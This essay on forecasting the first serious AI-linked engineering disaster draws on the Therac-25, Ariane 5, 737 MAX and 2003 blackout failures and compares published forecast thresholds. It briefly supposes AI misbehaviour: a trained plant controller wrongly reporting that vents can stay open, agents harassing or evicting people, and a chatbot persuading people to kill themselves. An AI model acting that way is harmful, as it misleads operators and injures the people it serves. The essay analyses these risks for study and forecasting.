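# What deadly and destructive control-software failures suggest about the first serious AI-linked engineering disaster

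## Terms and the method of forecasting from past failures

Control software moves or regulates physical equipment, or reports the equipment's state to its operators. It sets the beam in radiotherapy machines, steers rockets, trims airliners and raises alarms in power-grid control rooms. Faults in it have killed people and destroyed equipment since the 1980s, and engineers and official inquiries have investigated several of those accidents in detail. AI systems now write a growing share of new software, and in some machines they make the control decisions. If AI causes a serious engineering accident, what will it look like, and how large will it be?

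Much of the evidence comes from four older accidents, none involving AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some fatal, that a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine gave patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that the European rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because the same software error had shut down its main and backup navigation units. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio, where the computers of the utility FirstEnergy had been failing for almost two hours, across an area of some 50 million people. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost to the United States. Flight-control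 software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed two new airliners into dives that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

### A tank, a valve and a level sensor

A program that reads the level in an acid tank from a float once a second, and shuts the inlet valve when the tank is 90 per cent full, is control software. The program behind the control-room display is also control software, because an operator who reads 60 per cent there will act on it.

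Suppose the programmer typed 99 where the specification says 90. The typo is a *fault*, meaning a defect in the code, the design or the specification. It may have no effect for years if the plant never fills the tank more than halfway. A *failure* occurs when a system stops doing what its users need. In this example, that happens the first time somebody orders a full tank and the valve stays open past 90 per cent. The valve itself can fail because it has worn out, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The 99 was wrong from the day the programmer typed it, and it is equally wrong in every copy of the software.

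A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to harm if conditions are unfavourable, such as a tank above 90 per cent with the valve still open. The overflow might run harmlessly into a drain, or it might injure a cleaner standing under the rim. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this definition from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25. Dobbe explains that the definition is useful because designers cannot control every circumstance around a machine, but they can list the states it must never enter and design those out.

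Typing 99 for 90 is a *coding error*, because the program does not do what its specification requires. If the typo is corrected but the float sticks at 60 per cent, the program holds the valve open and the acid overflows. This is a *requirements error*. The program does what its specification requires, but the specification is unsafe or incomplete, since nobody wrote down what should happen when acid flows in and the reading does not move. Testing the program against its specification will catch the typo but not the missing instruction for a stuck float. The program could run for ten years without a crash and still be dangerous, which is why Leveson treats reliability and safety as separate properties.

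In a 2012 book that Dobbe quotes, Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to "requirements flaws, not coding errors", though this was a specialist's judgement rather than a count. Two of the four cases tend to support it. The supplier of Ariane's navigation unit followed the specification it had received, and Boeing and its regulator both maintained that the 737 MAX had met the certification rules. The Therac-25, which predates Leveson's twenty years, points the other way, because Leveson and Turner found that *race conditions* played an important part in the overdoses. A race condition is a coding error whose effect depends on the exact timing of two processes, as when the tank's operator types a new limit at the instant the program is copying the old one. The distinction matters for AI because a machine that turned specifications into flawless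 code would eliminate coding errors but not requirements flaws, so it would not solve the problem of the stuck float.

An *interlock* is a device or check that blocks a dangerous action whatever the control software commands. A separate float switch at 95 per cent, wired to cut the power to a valve that springs shut, would prevent both spills. The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had related software problems but injured nobody, because its makers had kept independent hardware interlocks. Those interlocks also hid the faults, which were discovered only after the Therac-25 had hurt people. A second computer running the same program could not replace the float switch, because it would contain the same 99. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when a system and its backups fail for the same reason. Ariane 5, which had identical software in both navigation units, is a clear example.

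### The outside view

We can predict whether a tank will overflow by listing what could go wrong and judging how likely each fault is, or by checking how often similar tanks have overflowed. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called the second method the external approach, now usually called the *outside view* or reference-class forecasting. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a future one to help predict it. The *base rate* is how often an event has happened in that class, per year or per unit of use.

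Reasoning from the details of one case tends to go wrong because it overlooks the combined chance of many unlikely mishaps. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner dismisses it. But ten independent mishaps with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance of at least one, and Kahneman and Tversky argued that people do not make this calculation intuitively. The outside view avoids this problem because past cases already include the mishaps that nobody listed. *Outside view*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and on average finished one day before.

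Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In McKinsey Quarterly, he describes asking a colleague on a textbook project how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that about 40 per cent had failed and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman concedes that these figures, recalled from memory, were not up to scientific standards, but they were enough for a baseline, the prediction to make when one knows only the category a case belongs to.

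Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the details away. In their procedure the forecaster chooses a class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly. Their example is an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The size of the correction depends on ρ, the correlation between predictions and results. An editor who can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time has a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is

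4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If ρ is zero, the forecast is the class average, however strongly the editor feels. Nobody has a track record of predicting first AI disasters, so ρ is presumably low here. A persuasive story about a particular AI system should therefore change the forecast only a little.

The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. At a ρ of 0.4, a moderate amount of insight into the case narrows the range by only 8 per cent. People relying on intuition narrow it far more. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, ranges that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time typically missed it more than 25 per cent of the time. Their formula assumes roughly bell-shaped outcomes. Accident losses are far more uneven, because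 one regional blackout costs more than a great many wrecked pumps, so the width of the range matters more for accidents than the average at its centre.

The best evidence on whether reference-class forecasting works comes from construction budgets. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, and *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), a study of 107 projects, found that the average overrun fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, and a smaller overrun means a more accurate budget, not necessarily a cheaper project. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found the results favourable on the whole but mixed. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement in the estimates. In another comparison, the method outperformed others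 only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. One earlier review in the sample had found no statistically validated test of the method outside engineering projects. The case for using it to forecast accidents therefore rests more on reasoning than on a record of successful accident forecasts.

### The choice of class

The method's main weakness is that its answer depends on which class the forecaster chooses. Our tank belongs to the tanks at this plant, to tanks with software-driven valves and to chemical stores in general, and each group has its own rate of spills. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so a forecaster who doesn't count cases still faces it.

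Narrowing a reference class makes its members more similar to the case being forecast but leaves fewer of them. A study of 52 projects in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues found that forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but less reliable as the classes shrank. A first event is the hardest to forecast because it has no predecessors of its own kind. Analysts who estimate the cost of fusion power plants face this problem, since nobody has built one, and some of them recommend using a class of other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Accidents with conventional control software can serve the same purpose in forecasting the first serious AI-linked disaster.

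The Therac-25, Ariane 5, the blackout and the 737 MAX cannot make up that class alone. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these are well documented because they were shocking. They also agree with one another, which can mislead. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people trust a small, consistent body of evidence more than a larger, messier one. The four cases show how a fault becomes harm, but the rates have to come from a wider set of more ordinary failures.

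AI enters the class in two ways. It may write or change conventional control code, as when a coding assistant produces the tank program. Engineers can read and test that program like any other, and older accidents are a close match. AI may instead make the control decisions itself, as when a model trained on years of plant data decides when the valve opens. Nobody wrote that model's rules one by one, so no line of the specification covers the stuck float. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes an invented scenario of this second kind, in which a windstorm disrupts a chemical plant's sensors, the trained controller keeps reporting that the exhaust vents can safely stay open, and chlorine drifts towards a city.

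Their plant is fictional, but the second route has already caused deaths. Dobbe recounts how a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a crossing truck in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the car's control system had not been designed to recognise such a truck and could not. From here on, an *AI-linked disaster* means an accident with deaths or large physical or economic damage in which AI wrote, changed or ran the software that failed. Whether one highway death counts as the first serious AI-linked disaster depends on the threshold for "serious", and published forecasts of AI harm do not all concern the same event.

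### Four questions and four figures

Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Forecasters have a further reason to avoid it, because AI may change one link in the chain from fault to harm without changing the others. We can separate the links by asking what the fault was, how it reached equipment and people, which defence was missing, and what ended the harm.

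In the case of the tank with the stuck float, the fault was a specification with no rule for a frozen reading. The fault reached a cleaner through an open valve while the control-room display still showed 60 per cent. The missing defence was an independent float switch. The harm ended when a technician shut off the supply by hand and the owner fitted switches to every tank of that design. If an AI had written the program, the fault might well have been different, but the missing defence would have been the same, because better code would not have added a float switch.

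Each case also yields four figures: deaths, cost, the number of harmful events, and the *time to withdrawal*, which runs from the first harm to the removal or repair of the faulty system. Deaths and cost need separate columns because a failure can be expensive without killing anyone, as with the loss of Ariane 5, which carried no crew. The number of harmful events can rise with the time to withdrawal. Suppose 200 plants use the same tank program and together have a spill every two months. If the maker withdraws the program two months after the first spill, there will be about two spills in total, but if the maker takes two years, there will be about thirteen. The 737 MAX was still in service less than five months after its first crash killed 189 people, when a second crash killed 157.

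## Deciding which event is being forecast

If AI had written the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the plane's two crashes might count as one AI-linked disaster, as two, or as none. The count depends on how large the event must be, what part AI must have played in it, and whether human negligence rules it out. Published forecasts differ on these criteria, and their probabilities for the years up to 2031 range from about 16 to 80 per cent.

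### The published questions

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts, has resolved one closely related question. Two users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved No, with a final forecast of about 1 per cent. The forecast was correct but is a weak test of skill, and the question concerned an attack rather than an accident.

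Two open Metaculus questions are about whether an accident "precipitated by AI malfunction" will happen before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars, and the other requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Under the rules, the AI system must behave unexpectedly. A disaster that somebody ordered the AI to cause does not count, nor does one that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

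In early 2025 Metaculus users gave the smaller event an 80 per cent chance and the larger one 25 per cent. By 17 November 2025 the forecasts were 80 and 40 per cent. These newer figures put very heavy weight on extreme outcomes. Any event that meets the larger threshold also meets the smaller, so they imply that if a malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion by the deadline, there is an even chance that one will also kill 1,000 or cost $200 billion.

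Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money and prices serve as probabilities. Its question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* concerns a single event that does $1 billion of damage. It values each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. The event must follow directly from the decisions, actions or output of an advanced AI model. A "traditional software bug" does not count, nor does an error by a narrow model such as a speech recogniser. The crash of an aircraft with an AI pilot would qualify, as would the collapse of a building that an AI designed. On 30 October 2025 the market gave a probability of 25 per cent by the end of 2026, 54 per cent by 2028 and 71 per cent by 2030. In July the figure for 2026 had been 34 per cent, while those for 2028 and 2030 had been nearly the same as in October, so traders had come to expect the event slightly later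 but did not think it less likely overall.

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) contains about 30 questions meant to make people commit to predictions that can turn out wrong. One is how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within three days. The AI must be the primary cause, which Carlini explains in terms of legal or moral fault. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a market on this question that runs to 2027. In December 2025 its odds of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage were about 15 per cent, but only about three people had traded, so the question's wording is more useful than the odds.

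In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that an AI system with the wrong settings will shut down nationally important infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner gives no probability and sets no minimum for deaths or cost. A one-hour outage and a week without power would both fulfill the prediction.

The newest forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 70 per cent, and the general public said 35 per cent. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters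 gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and a one-in-two chance of coming by 2035.

| Forecast | Size of event | Deadline | Latest probability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% (November 2025) |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% (November 2025) |
| Manifold | $1 billion, with deaths at $10 million each | End of 2028 | 54% (October 2025) |
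| Manifold, Carlini's question | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in three days | 2027 | About 15% (December 2025) |
| LEAP, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% (June 2026) |
| Gartner | Shutdown of infrastructure, no minimum | By 2028 | None given |

Multiplying LEAP's expert medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives a rough probability of about 16 per cent by 2031. Metaculus users gave a 40 per cent chance, over nearly the same period, to an accident that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion, which would easily pass LEAP's threshold as well. LEAP's event also covers more causes, since its forecasters had cyberattacks and military systems in mind along with accidents. Both differences should make LEAP's probability the higher of the two, so the gap reflects a disagreement between the forecasters rather than a difference in definitions. LEAP's figure is more recent and comes from a recruited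 panel, which is a reason to lean towards it.

A blackout that costs $5 billion and kills ten people would count for the smaller Metaculus question but not for LEAP, so part of the gap between 80 and 16 per cent may come from expensive accidents with few deaths.

### Deaths, dollars and days

Every threshold that can be met by either a number of deaths or a dollar loss implies a dollar equivalent for each death. That figure is $10 million for Manifold's question and the smaller Metaculus question, $200 million for the larger Metaculus question, and $2 billion for LEAP's. Under LEAP's terms, a costly accident with few victims has almost no chance of counting.

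By contrast, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, thresholds that equate one death with $100,000 of damage. It also includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the study's 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The article opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but an event could meet the study's definition without killing anyone.

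The figures are lower for deaths alone. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, estimated in October 2024 that AI had about a 10 per cent chance of directly killing more than a million people in any one year of the following ten. Individual estimates ranged from 1 to 40 per cent.

The period over which harm is counted matters just as much. Carlini allows three days. Another market on Manifold sets a threshold of 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 and counts the running total of deaths from self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. A large enough fleet would eventually reach that threshold without any accident that people would call a disaster.

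This affects one of the more specific predictions about the first disaster. In the June 2025 essay *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, Goedecke, a GitHub engineer, expects it to involve an AI agent, a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools. An agent can go wrong repeatedly with no person in between, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until a person acts on it. Goedecke's best guess is an "AI-powered Robodebt". Robodebt was the Australian government's automated system for recovering welfare debts, which pursued many people for money they did not owe, and Goedecke links it to at least three suicides. An agent in charge of debt collection, health insurance or tenancies might harass people, refuse them treatment or evict them.

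This is a plausible disaster, but most of its harm would come from thousands of separate decisions over months. Carlini's question would count almost none of it. Manifold's billion-dollar question also excludes cumulative damage from several incidents, although one of its examples of a qualifying event is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves.

Goedecke also compares AI with railways and airlines. The first mass-casualty railway disaster, which killed at least 50 people, came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive entered service. The first such airline disaster, which killed 12, came 11 years after the first passenger flight. Neither death toll would reach the smaller Metaculus threshold, so even the waiting time depends on how large a disaster must be to count.

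Older disasters suggest other forms the event could take. A diagnostic system or surgical robot could injure the patients it was meant to help, as the Therac-25 did. AI in a power grid or an air-traffic control centre could set off a cascade like the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the parts of a complex system depended closely on one another. There may also be no single event. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* gathered many smaller dangers in American cars and led to a new federal regulator. Most forecasting questions would not cover a public reckoning of that kind.

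LEAP's forecasters most often expected either AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with transport accidents lower. Industry insiders also seem to have attacks in mind. Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources expected a major event within six to 12 months, possibly a cyberattack that disrupts banking, the internet or utilities. OpenAI replied that its preparedness exercises do not treat such scenarios as inevitable. Nobody has said what would count as "a major event", so the sources' forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

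### Four old accidents as test cases

We can see how the criteria apply in practice by supposing that AI had written or run the software in each of the four historical cases, with everything else unchanged.

| Case | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Survives a negligence exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: six overdoses, some fatal | No | No | No | No |
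| Ariane 5: no deaths, a few hundred million dollars | No | No | No | Arguable |
| 2003 blackout: $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States | Yes, on cost | No | No, unless indirect deaths reach 50 | No |
| 737 MAX: crashes with 189 and 157 deaths | Yes, on deaths, twice | No | Yes, on deaths, twice | No |

The Therac-25 changed how engineers think about software, but it would not meet any of these thresholds. At Manifold's rate, its six deaths would amount to $60 million. Ariane 5 would also fall short unless the forecaster counted the cost of delays to the whole rocket programme. Either 737 MAX crash killed enough people to qualify by itself. The 737 MAX would also qualify on cost if the grounding of the fleet counted, but not if only direct damage did. None of the four comes near 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, so the even odds implied by the two Metaculus questions look high.

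Carlini's three-day window counts the 737 MAX crashes separately, so the worse one would score 0.189 thousand deaths. The blackout would score highest of the four, at several billion dollars, if most of its cost fell in the first three days. It is also the only case with the consequence Gartner describes, a grid shutdown. Gartner's scenario is slightly different, though, because a misconfigured system shuts the grid down, whereas in the blackout the alarm software had stopped working.

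Whether an accident counts also depends on what the AI did. If an AI model had moved the 737 MAX's tail in flight, the crashes would clearly count under Manifold's question. If a coding assistant had written an ordinary program to do it, it is much less clear that they would. A commenter raised this problem with the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in July 2024, wondering whether ChatGPT might have written the bug. The question's creator would hesitate to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. Carlini goes further and holds the engineer responsible for any failure in an AI's design that the engineer reviewed and signed off. Aircraft makers and regulators approve flight software before it flies, so under this rule a fatal software failure would not count even if an AI had written all the code.

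The word "malfunction" in the Metaculus questions causes a similar difficulty. The LessWrong discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* contains an early draft of the smaller question, which asked only about an event "precipitated by AI". One commenter brought up the Boeing software and asked how much AI a similar system would need for its crashes to qualify. The commenter also wanted to distinguish AI that proves unexpectedly untrustworthy from AI that performs reasonably well inside a badly designed system. Metaculus published the question with "malfunction" added.

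Under a strict reading, "malfunction" excludes requirements errors, the kind Leveson blamed for nearly all serious software accidents, because a program that follows an unsafe specification has not malfunctioned. The word can also be read loosely to cover anything that surprises the pilots. The rule that the AI must behave unexpectedly does not determine which reading applies, since behaviour that surprises a pilot can still match the specification exactly.

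### Why negligence removes most accidents

Negligence, in the last column of the table, is the most serious charge. The Therac-25's maker had left out the hardware interlocks of the earlier model, and it kept the machine in use after hospitals reported injuries. During the blackout, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped, and the company had let trees grow into its power lines. The House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and on the regulator's weak oversight. Ariane 5 is a doubtful case because the project's engineers never tested the navigation unit against the new rocket's flight path, which could be negligence or an honest mistake, depending on the standard applied.

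So the two cases that meet the smaller Metaculus threshold would both fail its negligence rule, and none of the four would count. The blackout might still count on Manifold. The creator of the billion-dollar question there was asked about people who failed to check on an AI although their contract required it, and called that "a clear YES". The same lapse can therefore disqualify an accident on Metaculus but not on Manifold.

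Another market, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. That rule would probably exclude the second 737 MAX crash, which came after Boeing had learned what the software could do, but the first would be open to argument. The rule therefore leaves out the repeated accidents that happen when a dangerous system takes a long time to be withdrawn. Scrooge McDuck, the pseudonymous creator of several Manifold markets on AI deaths, prefers a sliding scale in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, where an event counts less as an AI disaster the more easily one can point to a human blunder.

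The four organisations need not have been unusually careless for this to happen. A fault in a dangerous machine normally has to get past designers, testers, managers, regulators and operators before it hurts anyone. Suppose there were ten points at which somebody could have stopped it, and an inquiry has a 20 per cent chance of finding negligence at each. If the chances are independent, inquiries would find no negligence in only 0.8¹⁰ of accidents, or about 11 per cent. Lapses tend to cluster within the same organisation, which would raise that share somewhat. But large disasters attract long inquiries with powers to demand documents, and those inquiries are the most likely to find an ignored warning. The exclusion is therefore most likely to rule out the accidents that a forecaster most wants to count.

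Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, expects the failure Gartner predicts to be caused by "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". If an inquiry then found that the engineer had skipped a required test, Gartner would be right, but the exclusion could still lead Metaculus to record no AI disaster. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent probability that Metaculus users gave the smaller question. Either they expect AI accidents to involve far less human fault than software accidents have so far, or they expect whoever settles the question to apply the rule leniently. The second seems more likely.

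Excluding negligence is reasonable if the aim is to find evidence that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is a serious one. That was the aim of the LessWrong discussion, and an AI that harms people despite careful supervision is better evidence than an AI that nobody watched. Markets on "loss of control" have the same purpose. In May 2026 Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25 per cent chance of an incident of this type causing more than $100 million of damage during 2026. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are even less like forecasts of accidents, because a system capable of great harm might harm no one. For example, jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expected AI capable of killing hundreds or costing billions to arrive in 2025, and judges the prediction likely false.

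The exclusion does more harm than good for engineering accidents, because poor supervision is part of how control software injures people. Here, a *serious* AI-linked disaster therefore means a single accident that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of direct damage. Accidents involving human review or negligence can qualify, but deliberate attacks cannot. The blackout and each of the 737 MAX crashes would have met this definition if AI had been involved. The Therac-25 accidents and the Ariane 5 failure would not have, and an AI accident on their scale will probably happen before a serious one, since small accidents are more common than large ones.

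## Therac-25: radiation overdoses after hardware interlocks were removed

Although the Therac-25 injured only six people before it was withdrawn, the accidents are unusually informative because letters, memos and sworn testimony show what the people involved believed at most stages. Leveson and Turner based their account on patients' lawsuits and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They could not obtain the manufacturer's records of how it developed the software, so they had to infer that part.

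### How the machine worked

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to treat tumours. It used the electron beam itself to treat tissue near the surface. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the beam into a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

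A turntable above the patient carried the equipment for each mode. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam over a safe area. In the X-ray position, the target and filter sat in the beam's path. In the aiming position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam itself was supposed to stay off. The main hazard was an X-ray-strength current with the turntable in the electron or aiming position, because a concentrated electron beam would then reach the patient.

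Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French partner. Both were older French designs with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the industry-standard hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and left out many of those interlocks. The same computer moved the turntable and checked that it was in position.

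One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from the earlier machines. AECL produced very little documentation. Its quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner collected the dose estimates below, which are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads.

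| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
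| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Had terminal cancer; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. These patients survived for weeks or longer because the beam struck only a small area. Their exact doses are unknowable because different clinics got vastly different results when they simulated the malfunctions.

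### An edit within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for 180 rads of electron treatment on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added this shortcut before it installed the first machine, because operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

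The software ran several tasks side by side, and they exchanged information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the error from AECL's own description, which leaves some questions open. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
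2. The data-entry task read the stored mode, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds, because there were several magnets and the program paused for each one.
3. During these pauses, the program should have checked whether the operator had edited the mode. It did so only while a second flag was on, and it turned that flag off after the first pause. It therefore missed any edit made while it was setting the remaining magnets.
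4. The operator changed the mode to electrons during this time and returned to the command line. The keyboard task stored the change. Another task read the new value and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry task looked at the completion flag. The flag showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, but the program moved on to the next phase and never read the mode again.

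The machine now had its beam set for X-rays and its turntable set for electrons, and the software contained no check that the two agreed. This happened only when an operator edited quickly, so skilled and experienced operators were more likely to cause the accident.

The machine shut itself down after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The hospital's only explanation was a sheet attached to the machine, which described this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display also showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested. The true dose was enormous, but the ion chambers that measured it gave a low reading because the radiation exceeded what they could register.

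The operator had good reason to think the treatment had barely started. The machine had gone into a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear by pressing P, rather than a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset. She pressed P. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

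Pauses like this were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, an operator had resumed treatment four times while the display read "no dose". An operator has little reason to take a warning seriously after it has appeared hundreds of times without anyone being hurt.

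### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, in Yakima on 17 January 1987, came from a different coding error. The patient was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check his position on film. The operator rotated the turntable to the aiming position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for treatment.

During setup, the program ran one test routine several hundred times while it waited for other tasks to finish. The routine used a variable called Class3, and whenever Class3 was not zero, another task had to check the turntable's position. Each pass of the routine added 1 to Class3, although the programmer could have had it set the variable to 1 every time.

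Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. It therefore returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the position check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. The program allowed treatment to proceed with the mirror still in place, and the full 25-million-volt electron beam came on without the target in its path or the magnets spreading it.

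The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the test routine ran each time, the gap lasted about that long and recurred roughly every 26 seconds. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting within such a short window. A small change corrected this error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

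It is unclear which errors caused the 1985 overdoses in Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima. Leveson and Turner warn that the software may have contained further race conditions that nobody found.

### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same error in a Therac-20 that the university used to train radiation therapists. He could not reproduce it at first. But the machine's fuses and circuit breakers had long been tripping whenever a new class of students arrived, as often as three times a week, after which the problem would disappear for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Two months later, Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and that the cause was the data-entry error behind the Tyler deaths.

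The Therac-20 had separate circuits that kept the electron beam from turning on if the magnets were not spreading it. The same data-entry error that killed two people on the Therac-25 was therefore only a nuisance on the Therac-20. The machines differed in other ways, and there is no evidence that the Therac-20 had the counter error, but the missing interlock clearly explains why the data-entry error was deadly on only one of them.

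The fuses had been blowing since the university acquired the machine and could have been an early warning, but nobody connected them with the software until patients had died elsewhere. Even a report from Chicago might not have helped, because AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20.

### The hazard analysis

In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25's hazards using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, works backwards to its possible causes and combines their probabilities. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It counted computer errors only if they came from broken hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the computer selecting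 the wrong mode, and justified neither number.

Leveson and Turner do not give the units. Suppose the figures are per hour and each of the eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, or 22,000 hours in total. The expected rate of wrong-mode errors is then

22,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.00009 a year,

or about one in 11,000 years. In Tyler, a beam set for the wrong mode hit two patients within three weeks. The estimate may have been reasonable for alpha particles, but it said almost nothing about a patient's risk of receiving the wrong beam.

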